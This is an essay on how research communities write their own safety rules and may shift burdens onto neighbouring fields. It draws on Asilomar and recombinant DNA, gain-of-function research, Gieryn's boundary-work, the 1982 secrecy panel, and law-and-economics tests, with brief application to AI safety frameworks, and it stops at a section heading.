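# How research communities regulate themselves and shift burdens onto neighbouring fields

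## Background: how a research field comes to write its own safety rules

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast to write safety rules for research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape from a laboratory and infect people. Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who organised the meeting, and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, remarked that participants tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky.

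The obvious explanation is that the scientists were protecting their own work. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, also considered an innocent explanation, that each scientist knew their own material best and all of the experiments were in fact safe. The later record lends support to that view. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, reported no documented hazard to public health after 20 years and millions of experiments. Still, whether they are motivated by self-interest or honestly trust what is familiar, people who write rules this way are likely to put the tightest limits on the work they know least.

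A research community that writes its own safety rules also decides what counts as dangerous. Its definition may follow the evidence about risk, or it may spare the people who wrote it and leave the burden to a neighbouring field. A neighbouring field is one that shares the community's materials, methods or consequences but is not the main author of the rules. The same question now applies to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, since they publish their own policies on which systems are dangerous.

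### Self-regulation, law and grant conditions

Self-regulation means that a field's members write, and mostly enforce, the rules on their own work. State regulation comes from a legislature or an agency with legal powers, and binds people who had no part in writing it. Neither is very visible in most areas of science. In *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, Peterson (2010) writes that in 1970 scientists generally decided for themselves which experiments to do and how to run their laboratories. The three main exceptions were radioactive materials, tumour-causing viruses and human subjects, for which government set and enforced mandatory standards.

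Rules tied to funding fall between the two. The recommendations from Asilomar became guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, and any scientist who took NIH money had to follow them. David Baltimore, one of the conference organisers, told Grace that the NIH then supplied more than 90 per cent of research money. Private funders such as the American Cancer Society followed its lead. Companies had no obligation to the NIH but complied anyway. Berg thought they had little choice, because their laboratories were in the middle of towns where residents would have picketed them.

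Scientists had therefore supplied most of the content of the rules, and a government agency had given them most of their force. Grace treats the guidelines as recommendations rather than regulations, but Roger Dworkin, a law professor who spoke at the conference, called them the principal legal control on the field in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978). Who wrote the rules matters more than what they are called when asking who bears the burdens.

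### The usual steps

Later scientists have copied the way researchers regulated recombinant DNA. In the standard sequence, scientists inside the field raise an alarm, pause their work, hold a meeting and classify experiments, and a funder or government then adopts the classification.

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) dates the alarm to 28 June 1971, when Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object to a planned experiment. Berg's group meant to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the work. At a specialist conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, the biochemist Herbert Boyer described a much easier way of joining DNA, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. Berg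 later pointed out in *Nature* that scientists had raised the alarm, rather than the politicians, religious groups or journalists one might have expected.

In a letter of July 1974, a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to agree to a moratorium, or temporary halt, on two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses to other DNA able to copy itself in a cell. All scientists observed the moratorium, although nobody had the power to enforce it.

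Research fields seem to call for a pause when they cannot calculate the danger. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* compares five episodes, and in the three where scientists had no clear consensus about the size of the risk, some of them asked for a moratorium. The physicists of the wartime atomic bomb project calculated whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and continued their work.

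The 1974 pause allowed time for the meeting at Asilomar. Berg drew up the final guest list. Peterson counted 133 molecular biologists at the meeting, 50 of them from outside the United States, along with 16 journalists and four lawyers. The discussion went badly while the only options seemed to be banning the research or leaving it unrestricted. Berg recalled that the mood improved when someone proposed estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the precautions to it. One working group sorted experiments into six classes, from those with insignificant hazards to those too dangerous to attempt for the time being. The precautions were forms of containment, which can be physical (sealed laboratories) or biological (weakened organisms that cannot live outside the laboratory).

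The conference ended on 27 February 1975. The next day, a new NIH advisory committee held its first meeting and adopted the conference statement as its interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full guidelines followed in June 1976.

Researchers in other fields have raised alarms about their own work and held meetings without agreeing on a rule. Around 2005, some astronomers and others who search for extraterrestrial intelligence began to object to colleagues who wanted to send messages into space, in case something hostile was listening. They called for a conference. In 2007, a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted principles under which a broadly representative international body would decide whether to send messages, but AI Impacts found that the field never adopted them, and meetings in 2010 and 2015 settled nothing. Asilomar is still the model people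 turn to, and Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, saw its legacy as the approach to self-regulation rather than any specific rule.

### Why a field would want to do this

Scientists usually cite their expertise as the reason they should write their own safety rules. Very few people in 1975 understood what the new techniques could do, and a legislature would have had to ask those same people. The argument has merit, but people who are skilled with a technique do not necessarily know its hazards. Norton Zinder, a microbiologist on Berg's committee, recalled that most of the early researchers had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know the routine procedures for protecting themselves, let alone the public, from infection.

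Speed is another reason for a field to write its own rules. The interim NIH rules came twenty months after the New Hampshire vote. The moratorium also covered other countries from the start, which no American statute could have done. Guidelines are also easier to loosen than laws. Berg and Singer counted this among the chief benefits of the exercise, because the rules began strict and relaxed as knowledge grew, until most recombinant DNA experiments needed no regulation. By Fredrickson's account, though, nothing of substance changed until the end of 1978.

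Fear of outside law can also make a field's own rules stricter, as Dworkin saw firsthand at Asilomar. Speakers there mostly avoided policy, except to say repeatedly that the field must escape outside control. On the last evening, Dworkin told the scientists that they might be personally liable if their work injured anyone. The point would have been elementary to lawyers, but it shocked the scientists, and several of those drafting the conference statement told Dworkin the next day that it had strongly affected what they wrote. Dworkin had also advised them to err on the side of overregulating themselves if they wanted to keep outsiders away. A field's wish for autonomy therefore does not prove that its rules are weak.

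Dworkin's own objection was that scientists who decide what controls apply to scientists invite the charge that they are foxes guarding a chicken coop, and they cannot disprove it even when they have behaved well. Aidinoff and Kaiser go further in *We've Been Here Before*, arguing that self-policing by technical experts is never enough to earn public trust. Their main example is Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT. The city held months of public hearings on recombinant DNA and in February 1977 passed an ordinance that went further than the NIH guidelines. A biotechnology boom followed there, which is at least some evidence against the fear that outside rules would stifle the science.

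### Definitions before penalties

Penalties are usually the wrong basis for judging a field's self-regulation. The 1974 moratorium had none, yet it stopped the experiments it named. Its effect depended on the danger line, the definition that separates work needing restriction from work that may go ahead freely. Even a severe penalty applies only to work on the restricted side of that line.

A printing error made the letter from Berg's committee appear to cover more research than intended. When *Nature* published it, some words were missing from an early sentence, and British researchers who studied drug resistance in naturally occurring bacteria read it as a call to stop their work too. Although no one had threatened him with anything, Ephraim Anderson, who had spent years on this research, sent the journal an angry reply wishing that the committee had put its case "less pompously".

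The specialists who came to Asilomar understood this. They belonged to several small groups, including those working on viruses, bacteria and the cells of higher organisms, and Fredrickson described each group's suspicion that outsiders would restrict its research. Work placed in a high risk class had to wait for one of the few sealed laboratories, while work in a low class could carry on much as before. Such definitions also outlast the meetings that produce them. *Biosecurity Governance for the Real World*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, traces today's American system to two older assumptions, that dangerous knowledge comes in discrete chunks and that basic science is autonomous. Sociologists use Thomas Gieryn's term "boundary-work" for the way professions draw such lines to suit themselves.

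### Four cases, 1938 to the present

Chemists in Berlin found the first evidence of nuclear fission in December 1938, and in spring 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began urging colleagues to stop publishing on it. Some refused, but by April 1940 physicists outside Germany, Italy and Japan had agreed to withhold their results. The US Army took over American fission research in 1942, and the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 made whole categories of nuclear information secret by default, as Aidinoff and Kaiser recount.

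The main events in the recombinant DNA case were Pollack's telephone call in 1971, the moratorium of 1974, the Asilomar meeting of 1975 and the NIH guidelines of 1976. Cambridge passed its ordinance in 1977, and the NIH began to relax its rules substantially at the end of 1978.

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger properties, and the disputed ones make pathogens more transmissible or more harmful. In 2011, news broke that laboratories in Rotterdam and in Madison, Wisconsin, had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. Influenza researchers paused such work for a year from January 2012. The US government stopped funding certain experiments in October 2014, resumed funding them in December 2017 under a new review procedure, and ordered another suspension in May 2025.

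**Artificial intelligence.** The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that together determine how the model responds to a question. Training is the process of setting those numbers. A computer runs the model on an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, measures the error in its prediction, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training reward answers that people rate highly or that solve a set task. Developers don't write the model's abilities in by hand, so they have to test it to find out what it can do.

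A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so a model can lose that status without changing. Companies run many of these models on their own computers, where they can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and its developer cannot retrieve copies that people have downloaded.

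A safety framework is a policy that an AI company writes and publishes for the models it builds. In it, the company sets out which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. For instance, a company might decide that a model able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon needs stronger protection against theft before release.

Some of the people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe work or have worked at the companies developing it. In March 2023 an open letter signed by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others, asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. AI Impacts found no sign of a moratorium by the end of that year. Anthropic published the first of the companies' safety frameworks in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. In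 September 2025 California enacted a law that requires the largest developers to publish such a framework.

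## Boundary-work: how scientists define a field and disown its consequences

Researchers in all four fields had reasons besides safety to care where the danger line fell, such as funding, standing and freedom from outside control. The usual account of how such interests shape a profession's description of itself comes from the sociologist Gieryn (1983). *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* starts from the old philosophical question of what separates science from other ways of knowing. Karl Popper had answered that evidence must be able to refute a scientific theory. Others had proposed different marks of science, and later studies kept finding those marks outside science or missing from it.

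People decide every day what counts as science. School administrators include chemistry in the curriculum but not alchemy, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American research, gives grants to some physicists but not to psychics. Gieryn therefore treated demarcation as a practical problem for scientists, who gain money, jobs and credibility when the boundary is drawn in their favour. Boundary-work is the effort by members of a profession to define what belongs to it and what does not, in ways that serve its authority, resources or autonomy.

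### Expansion, monopoly and autonomy

One of the three goals Gieryn identified for boundary-work is expansion into territory that another profession holds. John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London, wanted public money and university places for science in Victorian Britain, and saw the clergy and the engineers as obstacles. When he compared science with religion, he called it practical and grounded in observed fact. That argument was less effective against engineers, because many Britons believed that self-taught craftsmen had produced the steam engine and the telegraph without help from scientists. Tyndall therefore described science as theoretical when he compared it with engineering, and said it was worth pursuing for its own sake, like reading Homer.

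Another goal is monopoly, or shutting out rivals who also call themselves scientists. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists competed with phrenologists, who claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. The anatomists argued that only trained experts could judge claims about the brain. George Combe, the leading phrenologist, told audiences to observe nature and decide for themselves. The anatomists won, and Edinburgh University refused Combe its chair of logic.

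Gieryn did not accuse any of these people of bad faith. Science is both practical and theoretical, so scientists can choose among several true descriptions of it, and their interests guide which one they use in public.

Autonomy is the goal that matters most for safety rules. Once a profession has money and standing, outsiders ask it to answer for the results of its work. Scientists can respond by separating the production of knowledge from its use by engineers, companies and governments. If the public accepts that separation, it blames the users for any harm. Gieryn wrote that this kind of boundary-work exempts members from responsibility by "putting the blame on scapegoats from outside".

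### The Academy's report of 1982

Gieryn's example of the pursuit of autonomy was a dispute over secrecy. Reagan administration officials believed that American science was helping the Soviet Union build weapons, and had begun to limit what scientists could tell foreigners. In March 1982 the National Academy of Sciences and the Department of Defense agreed to set up a panel on the problem. While the panel was working, the department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due to be presented at an optical engineering meeting in San Diego, although none of the research was classified.

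The panel published its conclusions that autumn in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). Gieryn found four arguments in them.

The panel first marked off university research as a core of science, which seeks knowledge for its own sake and passes on theories and findings rather than "recipes" for making things. It then argued that very little of military value leaked from this core, and that the Soviet Union got American technology through equipment purchases, spying, companies and individuals who broke trade law, and third countries.

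The panel next argued that controls would drive good researchers away from militarily sensitive subjects, cut Americans off from Soviet colleagues in fields where the Soviets were strong, such as plasma physics, and slow innovation. Finally, it argued that the United States would be safer if it stayed ahead of its rivals, a strategy the panel called "security by accomplishment", than if it tried to keep secrets from them. Staying ahead required well-equipped laboratories, and the panel remarked that federal funding for universities had levelled off about 15 years earlier.

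Basic research aims to understand something and applied research aims to use it. Gieryn noticed that the panel relied on this distinction only some of the time. When it argued that university scientists should be free of controls, it stressed the distance between their work and weapons, but when it argued for funding, it stressed that weapons and industry depended on that work. Both claims can be true, since a discovery may take years to become a product.

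The panel's text partly supports this reading. The panel wrote that "published basic scientific results rarely have direct military application", and in the same chapter it attributed America's lead in electronics to the free sharing of transistor research in the early 1950s. But two of Gieryn's quotations are weaker evidence than they look.

Gieryn quoted the panel as recommending no restrictions on "any area of university research", and cut the sentence there. It continues "be it basic or applied", and then allows restrictions on a technology that meets all of four conditions:

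- it is developing quickly, and the time from basic science to application is short;
- it has direct military applications, or has both civil and military uses and involves production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term;
- the United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

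The panel's formal line therefore depended mainly on military consequences. It did not run between basic and applied research at all.

In the other quotation, Gieryn attributed to the panel the observation that the difference between basic and applied research "was becoming less relevant" at the cutting edge of many fields. A staff consultant, Wallerstein (1982), wrote those words in a historical appendix, *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*. Wallerstein was describing the mid-1970s and listed the change among "disturbing new trends" that made technology easier to lose. The passage therefore gives a reason for more control and is unrelated to requests for money.

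The National Academies panel saw some of the danger inside universities. It singled out parts of microelectronics, where a visitor who spent months in a laboratory could learn how to manufacture a product. For a few such grey areas, it accepted contracts that would keep citizens of named countries off a project and give the government 60 days to comment on a manuscript. It also wanted officials to apply export controls evenly to scientific communication from universities and from industry, but asked them not to use those controls for grey areas in government-funded university research.

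### The exemption for fundamental research

Three years later the Reagan administration turned the panel's main conclusion into policy with the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive cited the panel's finding that universities were a minor source of leaks, and declared that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, which excluded proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. The government could control fundamental research for national security only by classifying it, unless a statute provided some other power.

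This was more generous to scientists than the panel had been, because the drafters dropped the four conditions and made no provision for grey areas. Their definition is based on whether researchers normally publish the results, not on what anyone could do with them. Under the matching export rules, a university that intends to publish a discovery can share it with a foreign researcher, while a company that makes the same discovery and means to keep it secret may need a licence to share it with a foreign employee. The rule has some logic, because a licence protects little once anyone can read the work in a journal. But that reasoning depends on publication being acceptable, which is what people dispute when a result is dangerous.

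Lewis Branscomb, IBM's chief scientist, wrote in *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a November 1985 *Physics Today* editorial, that the scientific community "fought hard for" the exemption. He also credited Defense Department officials, and pointed out that the exemption in principle covered open research in company laboratories. Agencies could still get round it by classifying a project or by using the export and munitions powers Congress had given them, and Branscomb thought the use of those powers needed watching.

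The directive is still in force. *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189* (2001) confirmed it for the George W. Bush administration, and *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, described it as current. Since 2001, Congress and the agencies have mostly left publication alone and restricted whom scientists may work with. According to the Association of American Universities (AAU), the defence act for 2025 bars Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with certain listed foreign institutions, and the act for 2026 extends the restrictions.

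The pressure grew during 2026. In July the NSF moved from case-by-case approval to a full ban on work with restricted institutions (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). The Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money, and *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) found in October that institutions were cutting them. By December the NSF had withdrawn some of its most contested proposals on grants, but *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) described continuing pressure to revise its security rules. Most of these limits are conditions on funding, as the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA were. The favourable definition that scientists won in 1985 gives them little protection against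 a funder who attaches new conditions to the money.

### From "what is science?" to "what is dangerous?"

Gieryn asked how scientists define science. A safety rule must instead define which experiments are dangerous, because dangerous and safe experiments alike are usually science, and often good science. Gieryn's account still partly applies, because he expected scientists to use the same style of argument to separate one discipline or specialty from another.

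In the 1982 dispute, the panel described university research as the production of knowledge and found most of the danger in what other people did with technology. Accepting that description of research made it easier to accept the panel's view of where the danger lay. A field writing safety rules can likewise argue that its own experiments are only research, and that the hazard begins when someone else builds, sells or misuses the result.

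Gieryn (1998), in *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, looked at disputes from phrenology to cold fusion and found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from non-science. On that view, nobody can check a line around science against the facts. But a claim about which research is dangerous can be wrong, because a bacterium that escapes from a laboratory either makes people ill or does not, whatever anyone calls the experiment. People may reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept, but that is a separate question from how large the risk is.

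A line drawn around dangerous research also imposes burdens, as the high-risk classes at Asilomar did. Boundary-work helps explain why the people who write a rule might want those burdens to fall on others, but deciding whether they have shifted a burden requires a separate test.

### Capture, jurisdiction and science advice

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler made the classic argument in 1971, proposing that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Capture requires a regulator separate from the regulated, and the evidence for it includes lobbying and officials who leave for jobs in the industry. A field that writes its own rules has no such regulator. It exerts its influence earlier, by supplying the definitions that a later regulator may adopt in good faith.

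Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) is closer to Gieryn. Abbott studied how professions compete for jurisdiction, the recognised right to do a certain kind of work. Clergy, neurologists and psychiatrists, for example, competed to treat people's personal problems. Abbott's theory fits expansion and monopoly well because it assumes that professions want the work. But nobody wants to do much of the work of safety. Screening orders for dangerous materials or repairing other people's software costs money and brings little prestige, so a field may prefer to leave such jobs to its neighbours. Gieryn's account of autonomy explains that preference better than competition for jurisdiction does.

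Sheila Jasanoff applied the idea of boundary-work to government in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of the scientists who advise American regulatory agencies. The contested boundary there is between science and policy, and whether a question is called scientific or political determines whether experts or officials decide it. Guston (2001), summarising the research in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, reported that blurring this boundary can produce better policy than insisting on it, but also saw a risk that such flexibility would leave science politicised. The distinction matters for safety rules because "how likely is an escape?" and "how likely an escape should we accept?" are easy to confuse, and technical experts have special authority only on the first question.

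### Could the theory be wrong?

A sceptic can object that boundary-work could explain any boundary scientists draw. On this theory, scientists are protecting their autonomy whether they exempt their own work from restrictions or restrict it severely to keep legislators away, as Dworkin advised at Asilomar. The theory also explains both Tyndall's claim that science is useful and his claim on another occasion that it is above mere usefulness. If no evidence could refute the theory, it would not be scientific by Popper's standard.

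The objection is fair when someone interprets a single line after the fact, but it is weaker against comparisons across audiences. If Gieryn is right, the same people should describe the same work differently to different audiences, according to what they want from each. Tyndall could have given every audience the same description, which would have counted against the theory.

An investigator can check danger lines in a similar way, but must write down the interests of the people who drew the line before looking at it, and decide in advance what would count as a failure. One failure would be a field that faced no outside threat and still restricted its own favourite experiments as tightly as a neighbouring field's equally risky ones. Gieryn's misattributed quotation shows why the order matters, because a reader who expects a distinction to fade can easily find a sentence in which it seems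 to.

The other objection is that the theory does not address whether a boundary is correct. Gieryn acknowledged this and left the public and legislators to debate whether the panel's advice was good for national security. A boundary can serve the interests of those who draw it and still be right, and the panel had better evidence than an explanation based on self-interest would suggest. The 19-member National Academies panel included a former director of the National Security Agency and a former head of research at the Pentagon. Six members with the highest security clearance met intelligence officials twice. They reported in *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) that every militarily important loss anyone had specifically traced had happened outside universities and open communication.

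The same six members conceded that the intelligence agencies had not focused on open communication because larger leaks took priority. They also passed on an official's estimate that Soviet and East European intelligence services had been involved in acquiring about 70 per cent of the militarily useful technology obtained from the West. Most of the remainder came from legal purchases and open publications, which included much more than university papers. The panel was probably right that universities leaked little compared with other sources, but it had weaker grounds for confidence because few people had examined that channel. The available evidence supported the same line as the members' interests did, so showing that they had a motive could not show that the line was wrong.

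The sociologist Donald MacKenzie gives a reason to doubt that insiders will be complacent. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, he described a "certainty trough". The people who produced the figures for a missile's accuracy knew how much judgement went into them and were fairly uncertain. People committed to the missiles but not involved in producing the figures were the most confident. Uncertainty rose again among people further away, such as opponents of the missiles or supporters of rival weapons.

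Gieryn's theory suggests that scientists who face outside controls will sound sure that their own work is safe. MacKenzie's suggests that they will be less sure than the managers and users one step removed from the work. The two are compatible up to a point, because Gieryn studied what scientists say in public and MacKenzie wrote about what people believe. A researcher can have doubts in the laboratory and still sound confident before a legislature. The recombinant DNA scientists showed some doubt through the moratorium of 1974 and some confidence in their own experiments at Asilomar.

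O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, cited the same pattern as a reason to be sceptical of risk assessments from people with political or financial stakes. They surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024, and 87 per cent thought that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 per cent in an earlier survey of the British public. These figures do not test MacKenzie's idea, because the question was about the balance of risks and benefits rather than how certain people were, and most of the public is far more than one step from the work. A better test would compare the people who train AI models with the executives and investors who depend on them. If MacKenzie's pattern holds there, letting managers rather than researchers set the danger line could make it laxer.

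## What it means to shift a burden, and how to test for it

A field can have a self-interested motive for where it draws the line between dangerous and safe work and still draw it in the right place, as the secrecy panel of 1982 may have done. To judge whether a convenient line is justified, an investigator needs a definition of burden-shifting that excludes some convenient lines.

### Burdens and neighbours

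A burden is a cost of safety, and it takes five main forms:

- research given up, when scientists abandon or postpone an experiment;
- containment, such as sealed laboratories and weakened organisms;
- testing, to find out whether something is dangerous before anyone uses or releases it;
- screening or repair, the continuing work of catching dangerous requests and fixing weaknesses that someone could exploit;
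- liability, the legal duty to pay for harm when prevention fails.

Some burdens are much easier to see than others. A budget shows the price of a sealed laboratory, but not the loss of an experiment that never took place. The legal paper *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) uses "costs" broadly enough to include losses that it would seem callous to price, such as a person's leg. Research safety needs a similarly broad meaning, because losing a line of research may matter more to a scientist than the price of any equipment. One burden can also turn into another. If a company tests its product less before release, its customers may have more to repair afterwards.

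In 1974 the British researchers who studied natural drug resistance were a neighbouring field to the recombinant DNA scientists, because both groups worked with resistant bacteria. The general public is not a neighbouring field. If a rule is too lax and people living near a laboratory fall ill, the rule has failed to prevent harm, but it has not shifted the burden of preventing harm onto them.

A burden shift is a danger line that spares comparable work by the people who drew it and burdens a neighbouring field, when neither the risk nor the cost of prevention justifies the difference. The line does not have to mention the neighbour. Calabresi and Melamed pointed out that when the law leaves the loss from a car accident with the victim, it has chosen to protect the injurer from having to pay. Similarly, rules that omit a necessary precaution leave it to whichever field cannot do without it.

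### The five conditions

Someone who says that a field has shifted a burden is making five claims, and all of them must be true:

1. The community wrote or dominated the danger line.
2. The line spares the community's own work of comparable risk.
3. Another field bears a real cost.
4. That field had little say in the line.
5. Neither the evidence about risk nor the cost of prevention explains the line.

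A similar test exists for regulatory capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) thought that people alleged capture far too readily, and set three standards of proof that require more than showing that the industry benefited. The accuser should give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

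The five conditions leave out intent because a scientist who sincerely overestimates the safety of familiar work can burden a neighbouring field as much as one who does so deliberately. Intent does affect how much blame the scientist deserves.

One condition for a shifted burden is that the community wrote the danger line itself. Guest lists, committee minutes and successive drafts can establish this. An agency's rule also counts if the agency took most of the content from scientists. But experts write most technical rules, so authorship alone proves little, and it is often unclear who belongs to the community. At Asilomar, the limits on work with animal viruses were self-imposed if the biologists were a single community, but could have been a burden on a neighbouring field if the virologists were a separate one. Because an investigator could get either answer by redefining the community,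 they should settle who belongs to it before looking at the danger line, using evidence such as training, journals and sources of funding.

Evidence that a neighbouring field bears a real burden includes laboratory budgets, cancelled projects, waiting times for sealed rooms and insurance premiums. But such evidence always exists. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, warned that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find them, and the same is true of losers. The test should therefore count only burdens that the neighbour would have avoided under a rule that treated both fields alike, and subtract anything the neighbour gained. For example, a company that sells containment equipment may profit from a strict rule.

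One test is whether the neighbouring field had a say in the rule. Invitations, attendance lists and written comments show whether it took part, and a comparison of drafts shows whether anyone changed the text in response. Absence doesn't prove that the neighbour was excluded, since it may have declined to come or may not have existed when the rule was written. In those cases, how the rule's writers responded to its later complaints matters more. A field that argued its case fully and lost has had a say, even if it dislikes the result.

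**What else could explain the line.** The relevant documents are the risk estimates and cost comparisons the authors had at the time, and any dissenting memos. This condition is the hardest to establish because it requires showing that nothing else explains the line, and an ingenious person can find a safety reason for almost any line. Reasons the authors wrote down before they chose the line deserve more weight than those they offered after someone objected. Even if the files contain no good reason, there may have been one that nobody recorded.

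### Comparable to what?

The condition about comparable risk is the hardest to apply, because the answer depends on whether risk is measured per experiment or for the whole field. Suppose field A runs 1,000 experiments a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of starting an outbreak, and field B runs ten, each with a one-in-20,000 chance. Each of B's experiments is 50 times as dangerous as one of A's, but A as a whole is about twice as likely to start an outbreak in a given year, at about 1 in 1,000 compared with 1 in 2,000 for B.

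A rule that restricts only B makes sense for deciding whether to allow a particular experiment, but less sense for deciding how much of each kind of research to fund. Safety rules that judge experiments one at a time share a weakness with accident law. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), reviewing the economics of liability, explain that a person who escapes liability by being careful has no reason to consider how often to do the risky thing.

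Another choice is whether to count the whole of a danger or only what it adds to existing dangers. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* proposed extra ethical scrutiny for research on microbes that spread efficiently between people, cause serious disease, meet no existing immunity and differ genetically from those now circulating. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, likewise defined such microbes as absent from the human population, and gave SARS and the 1918 influenza as examples. Both definitions exclude a virus that is already spreading, however deadly it is. This is reasonable because an escape would add little to an existing epidemic, but it also favours researchers who work on familiar dangers over those who create new ones.

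A third choice is whether to measure risk before or after precautions. If it is measured after, a poorer field will look reckless compared with a wealthy field that does the same experiments in excellent laboratories.

No baseline is neutral, but an investigator can narrow the choice. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) complained that his fellow economists kept comparing an unregulated world with an ideal one. He recommended starting from something close to the actual situation and asking whether a particular change would make things better or worse overall. For a danger line, the best comparison is an alternative that its authors could have adopted at the time, preferably one that somebody proposed and they rejected.

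The authors should also have to apply their baseline to their own work. If they restricted a neighbouring field because of the worst that could happen, they cannot excuse their own work because the worst is unlikely. If the verdict changes when the investigator uses another reasonable baseline, the condition remains unproven.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Even when two fields' work is equally risky, restricting only one may be justified if that field would give up less to prevent the harm. This argument starts with Coase, who pointed out that a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, but protecting them harms the factory. He argued that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm, whereas people usually ask how to restrain the factory.

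In one of his examples, a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year, a device to prevent it costs $90, and the residents could avoid the damage by moving or taking precautions for $40. A $100 tax would lead the factory's owner to install the device. That would be better than suffering the damage, but it would cost $50 more than having the residents adjust.

The cheapest cost avoider is the party that can prevent a given harm at the lowest cost. Guido Calabresi developed the idea in a 1970 book on accident law. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that he wanted to replace the search for fault with simpler rules that made the cheapest cost avoider liable. He aimed to minimise the total cost of injuries, precautions, spreading risk and running the legal system.

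Whom the law chooses to bear a cost matters more when bargaining is expensive, as it often is, because the parties then can't easily pay one another to reach the cheapest arrangement. Calabresi and Melamed imagined one polluter with 10,000 neighbours, who would struggle to buy the polluter out together because each would hope that the others would pay. When nobody knows who the cheapest cost avoider is, they recommended putting the cost on whoever could most easily pay someone else to take over the job of avoiding it. In research, that will often be the community that writes the rules, because it is organised enough to hold meetings and agree on a text, while its neighbours may be scattered.

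The next example also uses invented numbers. An accident would cost the public 60, and either of two fields could prevent it on its own. Field A would have to spend 10 to do so, and field B 30.

| | A spends | B spends | Public loses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Rule on A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Rule on B | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Rule on B, if B's cost were 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

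If A writes a rule that makes B take the precaution, A saves 10 and B spends 30, so the rule wastes 20. It is still far better than no rule. Carpenter and Moss similarly call capture "weak" if the public still gains from a regulation, compared with having none. The sensible remedy here is to move the precaution to A, because abolishing the rule would bring back a loss of 60.

If B could prevent the accident for 5, the same rule would be efficient, because prevention would cost A 10. That difference would justify the rule even if A wrote it for entirely selfish reasons, so it would not be a burden shift. B might still be owed compensation, and A could repay B's 5 and still save 5.

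Calabresi and Melamed described a rule of this kind for pollution, under which the victims may stop the polluter but must compensate it. They imagined a factory that burns cheap coal, employs poor workers and dirties a wealthy part of town. The homeowners could make the factory switch to better coal if they covered its losses.

The Arizona Supreme Court reached a similar result in March 1972 in *Spur Industries, Inc. v. Del E. Webb Development Co.* Del Webb had built a retirement town, Sun City, on cheap farmland near a cattle feedlot outside Phoenix. By the time of the lawsuit, the feedlot held 20,000 to 30,000 cattle, and the flies and smell were making houses hard to sell. According to ELR's summary (1972), the court closed the feedlot permanently but made the developer pay the reasonable cost of moving it or shutting it down.

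The facts also show how hard it can be to set a baseline. Cattle feeding on the site began in 1956, three years before Del Webb started planning the town, but the feedlot more than tripled in area after the first houses went on sale. Sun City's residents had no representation in the case, although their discomfort was central to it.

### When both sides must take care

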